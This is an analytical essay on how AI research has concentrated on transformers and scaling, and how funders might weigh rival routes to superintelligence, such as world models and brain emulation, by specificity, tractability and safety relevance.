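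The transformer benefited from being well suited to graphics chips. Koch and Peterson (2024), in *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture*, point out that doubling the length of a text roughly quadruples the work for a transformer, but only doubles it for a recurrent network, the design that transformers displaced. However, a recurrent network has to read the words in order, whereas a transformer in training can process a whole passage at once, which makes fuller use of a graphics chip.

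The most direct evidence in Hooker's essay concerns capsule networks, a design meant to recognise objects from unfamiliar angles. In 2019 Paul Barham and Michael Isard described how hard these networks were to train on specialised chips. The networks' unusual operations ran reasonably well on ordinary processors but very badly on graphics chips and on Google's AI chips, called TPUs. The hardware clearly put the design at a disadvantage, but nobody knows whether it would have succeeded on chips that suited it. Hooker concedes that such counterfactuals are hard to test.

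### Scores that reward the leading method

A benchmark is a standard set of tasks that researchers use to compare their systems. Koch and Peterson, who interviewed researchers and officials, trace benchmarking to the late 1980s, when US government funders had lost patience with AI and wanted progress they could measure.

Papers in the early benchmarking years often included a learning curve, which plots accuracy against the number of training examples. A method that learned quickly from little data looked good on this curve even if another overtook it later. Tables that list only final accuracy have largely replaced these curves, so methods get no credit there for learning from less data, the goal Flapping Airplanes is now pursuing.

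If papers get noticed for record scores, the safest plan is to slightly improve the best existing model. A new approach has to compete from its first paper with a method that thousands of people have tuned for years. Koch and Peterson estimated how often researchers published on different families of methods between 1993 and 2018. They found that neural-network papers surged in 2013 while output on the other families stayed flat, so the other families' share of a fast-growing field shrank. Benchmarks may have discouraged alternatives, but the same pattern would appear if neural networks were better at most of the tasks.

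Small gains on a benchmark may mean very little. *Position* (2026), which argues that the field should value ideas above scores, cites evidence that a model's rank often depends on which test set researchers choose, and that random variation between training runs can exceed the reported improvement.

Benchmarks can also help an unpopular method. In *Perspectives on the State and Future of Deep Learning* (2023), Andrew Gordon Wilson recalls the stigma around neural networks and thinks that without ImageNet, a large collection of labelled pictures, the field might have taken many more years to accept them. Neural networks needed a clear win on a test their supporters had the computing power to run. The network that won the ImageNet contest in 2012 took little computing power to train, but a challenger to today's language models would need far more.

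### One full turn of the loop

These pressures reinforce one another, as the history of image recognition shows. In 1989 Yann LeCun built LeNet, a network with three hidden layers and about 10,000 adjustable weights. In 2007 Andrew Ng and his students showed that graphics chips could greatly speed up the training of such networks. Graphics chips let Geoffrey Hinton's group train AlexNet, which had eight layers and 60 million weights. According to Koch and Peterson, its design closely resembled LeNet's. AlexNet won the 2012 ImageNet competition with an error rate more than ten percentage points lower than any competitor's.

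The score attracted money from large technology companies. Google bought Hinton's company, Facebook hired LeCun to start a laboratory in 2013, and Google bought DeepMind in 2014. By 2022, Google, Microsoft and Meta were spending at least $20 billion a year on AI research, compared with just over $6 billion from the US government.

Some of the money from deep learning's success then paid for chips designed around neural networks. Hooker estimates that a new chip takes two to three years and $30–80 million to develop, and says this makes economic sense only if the use for the chip will last more than three years. Neural networks met that condition because they were already part of profitable products, and Google designed its TPUs to speed up their matrix multiplications. Google's 2017 transformer suited these chips. That year Hinton, one of the founders of deep learning, and two Google colleagues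 published an influential version of the capsule network, a new idea that was held back because it did not suit the chips.

The loop has since spread to other kinds of data. *The Giant Hippocampus* (Seol, 2026) describes how the Vision Transformer cuts a 224-by-224-pixel picture into 196 square patches and processes them as a sequence, much as a language model processes words. Another system does the same with pictures of sound. Converting data this way lets a company enter a new field with the chips and software it already has.

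*Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) warns that hardware optimised for transformers could hold back diffusion models for text. It also says the hardware lottery can help as well as harm, because concentrating on what existing chips do well can speed up progress.

### Careers, imitation and revenue

Researchers have their own reasons to stay with a familiar method. In *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science*, Bao, Lu and Li (2025) followed 5,359 people who published at either of two leading machine learning conferences between 2003 and 2012. For each year up to 2022, they scored from 0 to 100 how closely each person's new papers resembled their earlier ones, and ranked the new papers by citations against others from the same conference and year.

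Until 2012, how closely researchers stuck to their own earlier work had almost no relation to their citations. From 2013, when deep learning took off, a ten-point increase in similarity to their earlier work was associated with a drop of about two percentile ranks in citations. In both periods, the same increase was also associated with about a quarter of a paper more per year. So before the shift, researchers who stuck to a familiar subject published more and lost little in citations. Researchers who had already been successful were also slower to change.

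Researchers who kept the same direction were cited only slightly less, and the data don't prove that keeping it was the cause. But a specialist in language models probably faces similar incentives today. Researchers who change direction immediately publish fewer papers, and the change only helps their citations if the field moves the same way.

High pay may not make researchers bolder. Llion Jones, a co-author of the original transformer paper, said in a talk reported by VentureBeat that people hired for as much as $1 million a year may feel pressure to prove their worth by going after "low-hanging fruit". Jones has a stake in this argument because his company, Sakana AI, recruits researchers by offering them more freedom.

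Companies copy one another because a rival's success removes much of the risk. After OpenAI released its first reasoning model, several laboratories followed within months, some using several times less computing power, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). Academics came close to reproducing DeepMind's protein-structure system AlphaFold 2 within seven months. Copying spreads good methods quickly, but it also means that everybody soon works on whichever approach succeeds first, much as in Zollman's fully connected groups of researchers.

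Companies have a financial incentive to improve products that already sell. A principal scientist at Apple told Koch and Peterson that adding data and computing power is "the path of least resistance", because it guarantees some improvement, while intellectual breakthroughs are unpredictable.

Suppose a company with $40 billion in annual sales can raise them by 5%, or $2 billion, by improving its current model. A new method with a 10% chance of creating a product with $20 billion in annual sales would add the same amount on average. But if half the new product's customers would simply switch from the old one, success adds only $10 billion, and the new method needs a 20% chance to match the upgrade. A start-up has no existing sales to lose, so it would gain the full $20 billion. The evidence that laboratories reason this way comes mostly from interviews, although OpenAI's "code red" over ChatGPT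 is consistent with it.

### What the bitter lesson supports

Supporters of scaling often cite *The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019). The essay describes the same pattern in chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. Researchers built in what they knew about the subject, which helped at first, but progress levelled off and simpler methods that used much more computation overtook theirs. The chess computer that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to capture how people understand the game. The same thing happened in Go twenty years later, once programs combined search with learning by self-play.

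Sutton concludes that researchers should prefer general methods that keep improving as computation grows, namely search and learning. He never mentions language models, but they fit his description because they learn from data and improve with scale. So do David Silver's reinforcement learning from experience and LeCun's system, which learns to predict and then searches for a plan. Sutton's argument applies most strongly against systems that depend on hand-written rules, including some neurosymbolic work. He also wants agents that "can discover like we can", rather than ones that contain what people have already discovered, which Silver could cite against models trained on human text.

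The argument also depends on computation becoming exponentially cheaper. Much of the recent growth in training computation has come from higher spending, which cannot triple every year for decades. Sutton also chose his four fields with hindsight and didn't look systematically for counterexamples. The essay gives good reason to distrust methods that stop improving with more computation, but little help to a funder choosing between two methods that both keep improving.

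### Concentration as a response to evidence

People who moved to neural networks after 2012 had good reason to. AlexNet had won a public contest by a wide margin, and others could repeat the experiment. Shared chips, software and tests then made each new result easier to check and build on. Koch and Peterson regret the loss of variety, but they conclude that AI made its most dramatic progress largely because the field narrowed its aims. MUFG, a Japanese bank, reports that even Jones, who is looking for a replacement for the transformer, says transformer research still has enormous value to offer.

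Predictions that scaling was nearly exhausted have been inaccurate. François Chollet, an AI researcher then at Google, told Koch and Peterson that returns had been diminishing for years and that a $10 billion training run might produce a model 20% better. Language models have improved far more than that since, although part of the gain came from post-training. Kitcher's model also implies that it is best to put nearly everyone on the leading route if returns to effort diminish slowly.

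Most of this evidence is about the method that received the money. Nobody has trained a capsule network on a billion-dollar budget, so the poor record of capsule networks is weaker evidence against them than the transformer's good record is in its favor.

### Whether laboratories could switch later

The concentration of effort on one approach would matter less if laboratories could change course quickly. The blogger Scott Alexander argues in *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (2026) that they could. He disputes the view that advanced AI must be far off because language models can't lead to it and a new paradigm would take a long time.

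Alexander first estimates how long a new paradigm might take to arrive, using Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that a thing's remaining life tends to be about as long as its current age. In one common version, something that has lasted T years has a probability of T/(T + t) of lasting at least another t years. The chance that it is replaced within t years is therefore one half when t = T and one quarter when t = T/3. The transformer was nine years old in 2026, which gives a 25% chance of an equally important advance within three years. For deep learning, which he dates to 2010, the chance reaches 25% after about five years.

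These figures depend on which past advance a new one has to match. Counting from the arrival of reasoning models in 2024 would give much shorter times. Alexander thinks the rule probably overestimates the wait, because the number of researchers has grown and AI systems can increasingly help. But the rule doesn't account for how hard the remaining problems are.

His second argument doesn't depend on the estimate. While language models keep improving, he expects frontier laboratories "won't risk" new paradigms. If progress stalls, he expects "a few months of confusion" while they try the proposals they already have, after which scaling will resume from where it stopped. ChatGPT came five years after the transformer, but he attributes most of that delay to building up scale, and the large computers now exist.

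Some laboratories are already looking for another architecture. Marcus reports in *Sam Altman concedes that we need major breakthroughs beyond mere scaling* that Sam Altman bets researchers can find one that is as big an improvement as the transformer was, and suggests using AI to help search for it. This makes Alexander's description of the laboratories look too strong, but it supports his conclusion that they could switch.

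#### What could slow the switch

A new method may not run well on existing computers. Most rival routes probably would, because they also train large neural networks. But a design more like capsule networks might need a new chip, in which case switching to it would take two or three years instead of a few months. *First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) points out that researchers can influence chip design and can write algorithms for hardware before it is widely available. To avoid the delay, somebody would have to start that work before the old method stalled.

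Skills also take time to rebuild after a method has been neglected. Koch and Peterson describe training large networks as a craft of intuition and trial and error, sometimes with thousands of false starts, so published papers would not be enough to revive the method. Universities could preserve such skills, but Hooker, quoted in Dubach's *The Most Expensive Assumption in AI*, writes that the growth in computing power "marginalized academia from meaningfully participating in AI progress".

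Laboratories and funders can choose only among proposals that exist, and most new ideas need years of work before anyone can judge them. LeNet was 23 years old when AlexNet, another convolutional network, won the ImageNet competition. Better computers would shorten that delay today, but some of a new design's problems may appear only when it is scaled up.

Finally, the old method may never clearly stall. Chollet thinks companies can always "squeeze some extra juice out of scale" by spending more. If progress merely slows, each laboratory can justify one more large training run, and it may be late before everyone looks for alternatives.

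### Who explores in the meantime

Laboratories with less computing power may take more risks. Epoch AI suggests that scarcity pushes them towards algorithmic "moonshots" that could save a lot of computation, while frontier laboratories keep to proven methods because a failed run costs them many times more. Competitive position explains the difference better than size alone, since a larger laboratory also saves many times more when a gamble succeeds. The leader can stay ahead with the standard methods, but a company using them with a tenth of the computing power can expect to lose.

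Epoch AI doubts that smaller laboratories will out-innovate the leaders. OpenAI and Google produced many of the most important advances, including transformer-based language models and reasoning models. The leaders have more of the computing power needed to test ideas at scale, and they can pay more for talent. The smaller laboratories' best-known inventions mostly make language models cheaper. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, reduced the memory that attention needs and simplified reinforcement learning. It took real risks on new algorithms, but this work did little to explore other routes to superintelligence.

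#### Does homogeneity slow research?

In February 2026, LeCun and three co-authors made the opposite case to Alexander's in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder et al., 2026). They want the field to replace its goal of "general" intelligence with a system that can learn to exceed people at any task people can do, and can also learn useful tasks that people can't. They would measure progress by how fast a system learns new skills. They don't insist on one architecture, but they favour world models and learning from unlabelled data.

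They write that "homogeneity kills research". They argue that shared tools and benchmarks build momentum behind language models, narrow the search and leave the field with a solution that is best only among similar ones. They accept Sutton's lesson about the value of computation but object to relying on one architecture.

Goldfeder and colleagues claim in a few sentences that homogeneity slows progress, but they give no data. They don't compare more and less diverse fields, or the same field before and after it narrowed. Koch and Peterson's history does compare AI before and after it narrowed, and it suggests the opposite for the 2010s. LeCun also has a commercial interest in the claim.

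Their argument that language models are a poor place to stop rests partly on one of LeCun's lectures. If each token has a chance e of being wrong, the chance that an answer of n tokens is entirely right is

P = (1 − e)ⁿ

If a model has a 1% chance of error on each token, the chance of an answer with no errors is 37% for 100 tokens and about 1 in 23,000 for 1,000. This calculation assumes that errors are independent and that no later step can repair one. Reasoning models often notice and correct their mistakes, so it poorly predicts how they perform on long tasks.

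AlphaFold, the main example cited for the benefits of specialisation, is a deep neural network built for one scientific problem. The example supports building different systems for different tasks, but it doesn't show that those systems need different underlying methods. Better evidence would come from comparing equally promising and equally well-funded research fields, some of which had converged on one method and some of which had not.

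## Specificity and tractability as criteria

No route has reached superintelligence, so funders allocating grants or chips can compare only proposals and partial progress. Specificity is how precisely a route's proponents define its goal, its mechanism, its intermediate results and what would count against it. Tractability is how much progress a funder can expect from an extra unit of money, computing power or talent. Specificity comes first because nobody can measure progress towards an undefined goal.

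### Four questions for a route

Many backers name artificial general intelligence (AGI) as their goal, usually meaning AI that matches people in every area. Demis Hassabis defines it as a system with every cognitive ability of the human mind, according to a Chinese news report, 澎湃新闻's *从“三到五年”到“两到三年”，哈萨比斯预测通用人工智能将更快出现* (2026). That is too broad to test directly. In February 2026 he proposed a narrower "Einstein test", described in 程's *被谷歌下架的哈萨比斯，对AGI改口了* (2026). An AI would receive only scientific knowledge from before 1901 and would have to derive Einstein's results of 1905, including special relativity, without hints. Anyone could tell whether a system had passed. But a model trained only on writing from before 1901 would have far less text to learn from than today's models, and a failure might reflect that shortage.

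The proposed mechanism for brain emulation is unusually well specified. Zanichelli and colleagues call a model a simulation if it only matches a brain's outputs, and an emulation if it reproduces the internal causes of those outputs. A language model trained on someone's diary is a simulation. If asked about a childhood memory that the diary omits, it would probably invent one, whereas an emulation would either have the memory or report that it was missing. The project's website, *State of Brain Emulation 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025), sets a minimum standard. The model must cover at least 95% of the neurons across 95% of the brain's volume, follow an accurate wiring map, distinguish types of cell, and run at the speed of neuronal spikes. Safe Superintelligence, by contrast, has not published a mechanism that outsiders could judge.

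An interim milestone is useful if rival routes would be unlikely to reach it. Prettier video would be weak evidence for a world-model company's approach, because video generators are improving anyway. A robot that handled unfamiliar objects after less practice than one controlled by a language model would be much better evidence. DARPA's Heilmeier questions also ask for exams along the way, but passing an exam doesn't distinguish a team's approach if its competitors would pass too.

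One criterion is whether any result would count against a route, and brain emulation does badly on it. Zanichelli and colleagues concede that the field has no standard way to evaluate a model and that nobody knows which biological details matter. If an emulated worm misbehaves, its makers can blame missing hormones, proteins or supporting cells instead of the approach. Supporters of scaling can likewise attribute any failure to too little computing power. Either explanation may be correct in a particular case, but a funder should ask in advance how much more detail or computing power would settle the matter.

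### The argument against a single north star

Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025), in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, make the fullest case for specific goals. They describe six traps that talk of AGI makes worse:

- People use the same word and wrongly assume that they agree on the goal.
- Vague concepts lead to experiments that can't refute anything.
- Researchers present political and ethical choices as purely technical ones.
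- Luck or financial incentives, rather than merit, decide which goals the field adopts.
- Developers rely on a system being "general" to put off deciding what it is for.
- The field leaves out people and disciplines that could improve its goals.

OpenAI's definitions of AGI illustrate the false agreement, since a system could meet one without meeting the other. Its charter describes AGI as systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues cite reporting that an agreement with Microsoft instead required systems able to generate at least $100 billion in profits.

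They recommend more specific goals, a wider range of goals and approaches, and a larger say for outsiders. They also suggest spreading computing power more evenly among approaches.

Defenders of a broad goal can reply that it helps people work together. Since its founding, DeepMind has described its mission as solving intelligence and then using it to solve everything else, and under that mission it has worked on board games, protein structures and language models. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues consider a related reply, that better definitions could rescue AGI as a goal. One proposal is to grade AI by level, much as engineers grade self-driving cars. They answer that a single unifying vision conflicts with variety, and that "intelligence" and "generality" attract hype however carefully researchers define them. But they can't rule out a version of the goal that avoids the traps they describe.

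A grand goal can attract staff and money, but it can't help anyone divide them among projects, because advocates of nearly every technical path say theirs leads to it. DeepMind, for example, kept its slogan when it moved from game-playing agents to language models. A laboratory can keep such a slogan and still judge each project by narrower milestones.

The paper also treats variety of goals and variety of approaches as parts of one recommendation, although one can exist without the other. Kitcher's chemists all want to find the same molecular structure and still do best when they use different methods. The paper supports an even division of computing power mainly with research on group problem-solving, but the best split in the ten-team example was uneven.

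Many researchers already reject AGI as the main aim. According to van der Weij's summary of a 2025 survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), 77% of respondents prioritized systems with an acceptable balance of risks and benefits over the direct pursuit of AGI.

#### Whether specificity penalises young ideas

Researchers with a new idea can rarely say when it will produce results. In 2004, Geoffrey Hinton's group could not have promised to win an image-recognition contest by a given date, because the contest did not exist yet. A funder who insisted on a date would probably have turned the group down, and Blili-Hamelin and colleagues themselves cite the long neglect of deep learning as a serious mistake.

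Their distinction between exploratory and confirmatory research offers a solution. Exploratory work looks for something worth testing, and confirmatory work tests a hypothesis fixed in advance. They complain that most machine-learning papers present exploratory work as confirmatory. Researchers who admit their work is exploratory can answer the four questions about the next experiment without mentioning superintelligence. Hinton's group, for example, could have said what it wanted to understand about perception, which networks it would train, and what would make it try something else.

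Funders should demand more detail for larger grants. CIFAR's grants to Hinton's group were small enough to justify some vagueness. The Human Brain Project was so expensive that its lack of milestones should have stopped it.

Specific tests can also distort research. François Chollet designed ARC, a set of puzzles, partly to encourage new approaches. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues are sceptical of it because laboratories now chase records on it as they do on other benchmarks. A funder can reduce this problem by choosing several tests and keeping some private.

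### Good done per extra dollar

Funders influenced by effective altruism, a movement that tries to find where money does the most good, often compare problems with three ratios:

importance = good done ÷ % of the problem solved

tractability = % of the problem solved ÷ % increase in resources

neglectedness = % increase in resources ÷ extra dollar

The importance, tractability and neglectedness framework estimates the good done per extra dollar by multiplying three factors. Importance is the good done per percent of the problem solved, tractability is the percent of the problem solved per percent increase in resources, and neglectedness is the percent increase in resources per extra dollar. In ordinary use, tractability has a broader meaning, progress per extra dollar, which in this framework is tractability multiplied by neglectedness.

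If the world spent $100 million a year on brain emulation and $50 billion on language models, an extra $1 million would raise the first budget by 1% and the second by 0.002%, so emulation would be 500 times as neglected. Emulation would still be the worse choice if raising its budget by 1% did less than 1/500 as much good as raising the language model budget by 1%. Neglectedness alone isn't enough to choose a path, since a path may have little funding because experts examined it and found it hopeless.

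#### Routes that need a minimum scale

The product is always correct as arithmetic, and mistakes come from assuming that tractability stays the same at every level of funding. A mouse brain map would cost about $7 billion at $100 per neuron. Suppose a complete map is worth $14 billion and an incomplete one is worth nothing. A funder with $70 million can pay for 1% of the map, which produces nothing unless others pay for the remaining 99%. Assuming smooth progress would put the value of that grant at $140 million, or $2 for each dollar. Only a funder with the whole $7 billion could get that return alone.

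The better method is to compare complete plans:

return = (expected value with the grant − expected value without it) ÷ size of the grant

If the $70 million raised the chance of a finished map from 10% to 11%, it would again be worth $140 million, though the other funders would have to give up whatever else they could have bought. A small funder might do better to try to lower the cost of mapping. Halving the cost per neuron would save $3.5 billion, so a $70 million project with a 5% chance of doing that would save $175 million on average, provided somebody eventually builds the map.

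In practice, partial maps have some value to neuroscientists, so the threshold is less sharp than in this example. The same difficulty arises for a learning method that shows its advantages only in very large models. A funder who tests it at a tenth of the necessary size may wrongly conclude that more money would not help.

### What scaling laws predict

Scaling laws are the best evidence of tractability that any route has. They describe how a language model's loss, the average per token of the −log p that pretraining minimises, falls as the model and its training data grow. In 2022 DeepMind researchers trained more than 400 models and fitted the formula

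L = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28

Here N is the number of weights and D is the number of training tokens. The constant 1.69 is an estimate of the loss that would remain however large the model became, because nobody can predict text perfectly. The other two terms are avoidable loss. Both follow power laws, so multiplying N or D by ten always divides the corresponding term by a fixed factor.

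For a model with 70 billion weights trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, the formula gives a loss of 1.94. Making both ten times larger takes about 100 times as much computation and lowers the loss to 1.81. On this path, 1% more computation removes about 0.15% of the avoidable loss. That figure is tractability in the effective-altruist sense, and it stays nearly constant over a wide range. Each doubling of computation removes about 10% of the remaining avoidable loss but takes twice as much additional computation as the previous doubling.

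Laboratories can therefore use small training runs to plan large ones. OpenAI reported in 2023 that it had predicted GPT-4's final loss from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of its computing power. Backers of the other routes have no prediction method as well tested. However, the formula assumes that developers can find ten times as much good text. It also covers only pretraining, while much of the recent progress has come from reinforcement learning.

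#### Why the loss says little about abilities

A loss of 1.94 corresponds to a typical probability of about 14% for the correct next token, and a loss of 1.81 to about 16%. Nobody could tell from those numbers whether the larger model can prove a theorem, because the loss is averaged over every token, most of them ordinary words, and only a few tokens may decide whether an argument works.

If one token in every thousand is decisive, raising a model's probability of getting it right from 1% to 90% lowers the average loss by only ln(90)/1,000, or about 0.0045. A large gain in ability could therefore change the loss only in the third decimal place. Learning to imitate punctuation and style could lower it by ten times as much.

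Claims about AI abilities can become outdated quickly. On 12 August 2026, Howlett's Scientific American article *No, Anthropic's AI didn't just solve math's hardest problem* reported that Claude had made significant progress on a problem related to the Riemann hypothesis but couldn't prove the hypothesis itself. That was accurate at the time, but the proof came 100 days later.

### Four routes compared

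Backers rarely say what would change their minds, so the tests below are suggestions.

| Route | Goal and mechanism | Result to look for next | Result that would count against it | What extra resources buy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scaling language models | Broad ability from predicting text, followed by reinforcement learning | A major discovery in a field where computers can't check the answer | Long, open-ended tasks stop improving despite much more computing power | A predictable fall in loss, with unpredictable abilities |
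| World models | Planning by predicting what actions will do | Robots that manage unfamiliar tasks with little practice | More video stops helping, or language models do equally well at physical tasks | Probably large gains, if developers can find the data |
| Reinforcement learning from experience | New knowledge from trial and error, without human examples | A useful skill learned where no good simulator exists | Each system works only in its own simulator | Unknown outside games |
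| Whole brain emulation | A working copy of a particular brain | A worm or fly model that predicts responses to new interventions | Complete data on a small animal still fail to produce a faithful model | Possibly a small animal for a few hundred million dollars; mammals cost billions |

Scaling language models is the most tractable route on present evidence, though its backers explain less about why particular abilities appear.

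World models are at an earlier stage. Oliver Cameron, who runs the world-model company Odyssey, told Transformer that current systems are "sort of GPT-2 equivalents". GPT-3 had more than 100 times as many weights as GPT-2, so his comparison suggests that a large improvement is within reach. But Cameron is selling a world model, and a method that eventually fails might look much like a successful one at this stage. The data are also harder to collect than text, so start-ups pay people to film themselves cooking and doing laundry with cameras on their foreheads.

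Reinforcement learning from experience has succeeded mainly in games. Skill at chess doesn't carry over to protein folding, but David Silver hopes the same learning procedure will work for both. Until his company publishes results, outsiders can't estimate what another $1 billion would achieve.

#### The state of brain emulation

The most striking recent demonstration is the virtual fruit fly described in Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026). The fly follows taste cues to food, stops to clean dust off its antennae, and eats. Events in the virtual world stimulate the corresponding neurons in a brain model with about 140,000 neurons and 50 million connections. The model updates, a few of its output neurons set the body's speed and direction or start an action, and the body's movement changes what the fly senses. The cycle repeats every 15 milliseconds.

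According to The Decoder, Eon describes this as a complete brain emulation connected to a body, but the company's technical account is more modest. Separate controllers, trained to imitate real flies, produce the leg movements. The brain model steers them through a handful of the more than 1,000 neurons that carry commands to a fly's body, and the team set some of those links by hand. Vision barely affects the fly's behaviour, and the model largely lacks hunger, hormones and learning. The company acknowledges that it has not proved that wiring alone can reproduce a fly's full behaviour.

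Better evidence would require recording and mapping the brain of the same animal, which is rarely done. The best recordings cover about 80% of a zebrafish larva's brain and half of the worm's neurons, according to Zanichelli and colleagues. They think a faithful emulation of an animal with fewer than a million neurons is increasingly plausible within the decade, at a cost in the low hundreds of millions of dollars. One of them, Philip Shiu, worked on Eon's fly and owns shares in the company, which gives him a financial interest in optimistic forecasts.

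Eon plans to emulate a mouse brain within two years, a goal specific enough that failure would be visible. It will probably miss its date, because the largest densely mapped piece of mouse brain contains about 120,000 neurons, or 0.17% of the neurons in a mouse brain. The Allen Institute, which had a scientist working on the Zanichelli report, estimates that human brain emulation is a few decades away. Google Research, which helped map a complete male fly brain, says that modelling a human brain is still out of reach.

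Missing brain data is a bigger obstacle to brain emulation than a shortage of chips. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that running a human-scale model would take 1–3 petabytes of memory and about 10¹⁹ operations per second. At 80 gigabytes per H100 chip, that much memory would require 12,500 to 37,500 chips, roughly 1–2% of what OpenAI had at the end of 2025. Moving data between so many chips would be difficult, but a funder who wants to advance this route should buy microscopes first, because nobody has the brain data needed to run the model.

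### Whether scaling is enough

Sceptics most often cite the AAAI survey, in which about 76% of respondents thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. Fortune (2025) presents this result as support for Yann LeCun's view. The Decoder reports that the accompanying panel identified gaps including long-term planning, continual learning, memory of past events and causal reasoning.

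The survey had 475 respondents, of whom 67% worked in universities and 19% in companies. Academics have less financial interest in scaling, but also less access to the largest unreleased models. Respondents could choose which topics to answer, and only 31% answered the questions on robots and other embodied AI (AAAI, 2025). The 76% figure may therefore also come from fewer than 475 people, and they may have been unusually interested in the subject. The question covered only current approaches, so someone who expected language models to succeed after one more invention could have answered "unlikely". The survey also predates nearly all the evidence from 2026.

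Hassabis takes such a middle position. Transformer reports that while he still ran DeepMind, he said there was a roughly 50% chance that one or two big ideas were still missing. Yet his forecasts have shortened. He used to expect AGI in five to ten years, then said three to five early in 2026 and two to three by October. These views are compatible if he thinks somebody will soon find any missing idea. He has published no calculation behind them, and although his judgement is better informed than most, he has a stake in the outcome.

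A 50% chance that language models lack an idea needed for superintelligence wouldn't justify spending half the money on rival approaches. If five rivals were equally likely to supply the idea, each would have a 10% chance of doing so, or less if the idea could also come from language model research. But a first test of a rival may cost far less than another frontier training run.

#### What the mathematical proofs settle

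A stronger claim is that models trained on human text can only recombine what people already know, and the mathematics of 2026 is the best test of it. De Toffoli and Duede report in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that AI disproved an 80-year-old conjecture of Paul Erdős in May, OpenAI released a proof of the Navier–Stokes problem in fluid dynamics in September, and hundreds of other solutions followed in October. On 20 November the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof he had found with Claude of the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers.

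The proof is correct. It consists of 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it a day later, after dozens of people had compiled the code and several independent programs had checked it. Rubinstein's *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that his checks of all 175,187 files found no errors, and that the theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms.

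Mathematicians had looked for this proof since 1859. If finding it counts as recombination, so does most human mathematics, and being limited to recombination no longer rules out much. Axios' *AI is changing math* (2026) reports that, after Claude's earlier progress in the summer, the mathematician Andrew Sutherland called it "capable of doing interesting mathematical research".

De Toffoli and Duede object that a proof should give people insight, and that these proofs don't. *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) describes mathematicians struggling with an argument that Alpöge says would fill about 60,000 pages. The objection is a fair complaint about the proof's usefulness, but it doesn't affect whether the result is new. The proof is also becoming easier to understand. A shortened version appeared within five days, which Rubinstein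 also checked, and he has drafted a 265-page guide, though it still leaves thirteen steps unproved.

Others now say that real creativity means inventing a question as good as the Riemann hypothesis. Häggström (2026), in *On creativity, the Riemann hypothesis, powers of two and the death machine*, replies that AI can't yet meet this standard almost by definition, because a problem takes years to become that prestigious and the best models have done research-level mathematics for less than a year. He is right about the timing, but whether AI can invent fruitful concepts remains open.

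The proofs are weaker evidence about superintelligence outside mathematics. A computer can check a mathematical argument immediately and with very little computation, which suits reinforcement learning. Biology and engineering need slow physical experiments, and many questions in politics or business have no agreed test. The proofs also don't show that scale alone was responsible, because Claude's training combines pretraining with reinforcement learning and any new methods Anthropic hasn't published. They do make it much harder to justify a rival route by claiming that language models can't discover anything.

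### Waiting for automated research

If language models can do research, they may be able to explore the other routes to superintelligence for less than people can today, which strengthens the case for waiting to explore them.

Automated tracing with AI has helped lower the cost per neuron of mapping brains, and recent methods have reduced the software's error rate tenfold. Suppose mapping a mouse brain costs $7 billion now, and there is a 50% chance that better software will cut this to $700 million within three years. Waiting lowers the expected cost to $3.85 billion, so it is worthwhile unless the delay does more than $3.15 billion of harm.

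A funder could start imaging a mouse brain now and leave the proofreading until it gets cheaper. Schons writes that the Wellcome Trust's estimate for the imaging assumes 20 electron microscopes running continuously for about five years. Software can't speed that up much, but imaging is a small part of the total cost.

The savings from replacing human researchers with AI may be limited for new learning algorithms. If computing takes 60% of a neolab's budget, even AI that cost nothing would cut the cost of a project by at most 40%, unless it also designed experiments that needed fewer chips. It might do this, for example, by predicting from small tests which designs will fail at scale.

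The main weakness of waiting is that it depends on the favoured route succeeding. Suppose language models have a 70% chance of producing good automated researchers, who could then explore every other route at a tenth of today's cost. Funders who had waited would save most of their money. In the other 30% of cases, language models stall before producing such researchers, and the world needs another route after the neglected ones have lost years of work. Brain emulation has too few specialists to expand quickly.

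## Safety relevance as a criterion

A route's safety relevance is the effect that funding it has on the chance that advanced AI turns out safe. This depends on how dangerous the route is, what would be built otherwise, and whether the money changes which comes first. Some kinds of AI may be easier to control than others, so a funder who waits for language models to explore the other routes is making a decision about safety as well as cost, because waiting means accepting that language models will probably reach superintelligence first.

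### Changing the order of arrival

Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, proposed differential technological development, in which society tries to delay dangerous technologies and speed up beneficial ones, especially those that protect people from the dangerous ones. For example, engineered viruses will do less harm if vaccines and antiviral drugs arrive first, even if both would have arrived eventually. Bostrom also thought that superintelligence should ideally come before advanced nanotechnology, because it could help people control nanotechnology but not the other way round.

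Nick Bostrom applied the principle of differential technological development to AI in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. The philosopher Toby Ord endorsed the principle in *The Precipice* (2020) and stressed speeding up protective technologies, since preventing a dangerous one may be too difficult. In 2022 Jonas Sandbrink and colleagues distinguished several ways a technology can protect people. A safety technology, such as a better method of checking a language model's reasoning, makes a dangerous technology less likely to do harm. A defensive technology, such as software that repairs security holes before an AI can exploit them, limits the damage. A substitute offers similar benefits with less danger.

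A safer route to superintelligence does little good until it works well enough for people to use it instead of the less safe one, and most rival routes are years behind language models. A better method for checking AI systems, by contrast, is useful as soon as one laboratory adopts it.

#### When safety work speeds up the danger

Safety research can also make AI more capable. In 2017, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind developed a way to train AI from human preferences, partly because it is hard to write a reward that captures what people want. The method later helped turn language models from text predictors into assistants that people would pay for. It probably made each model safer, but it also helped start the race that followed ChatGPT.

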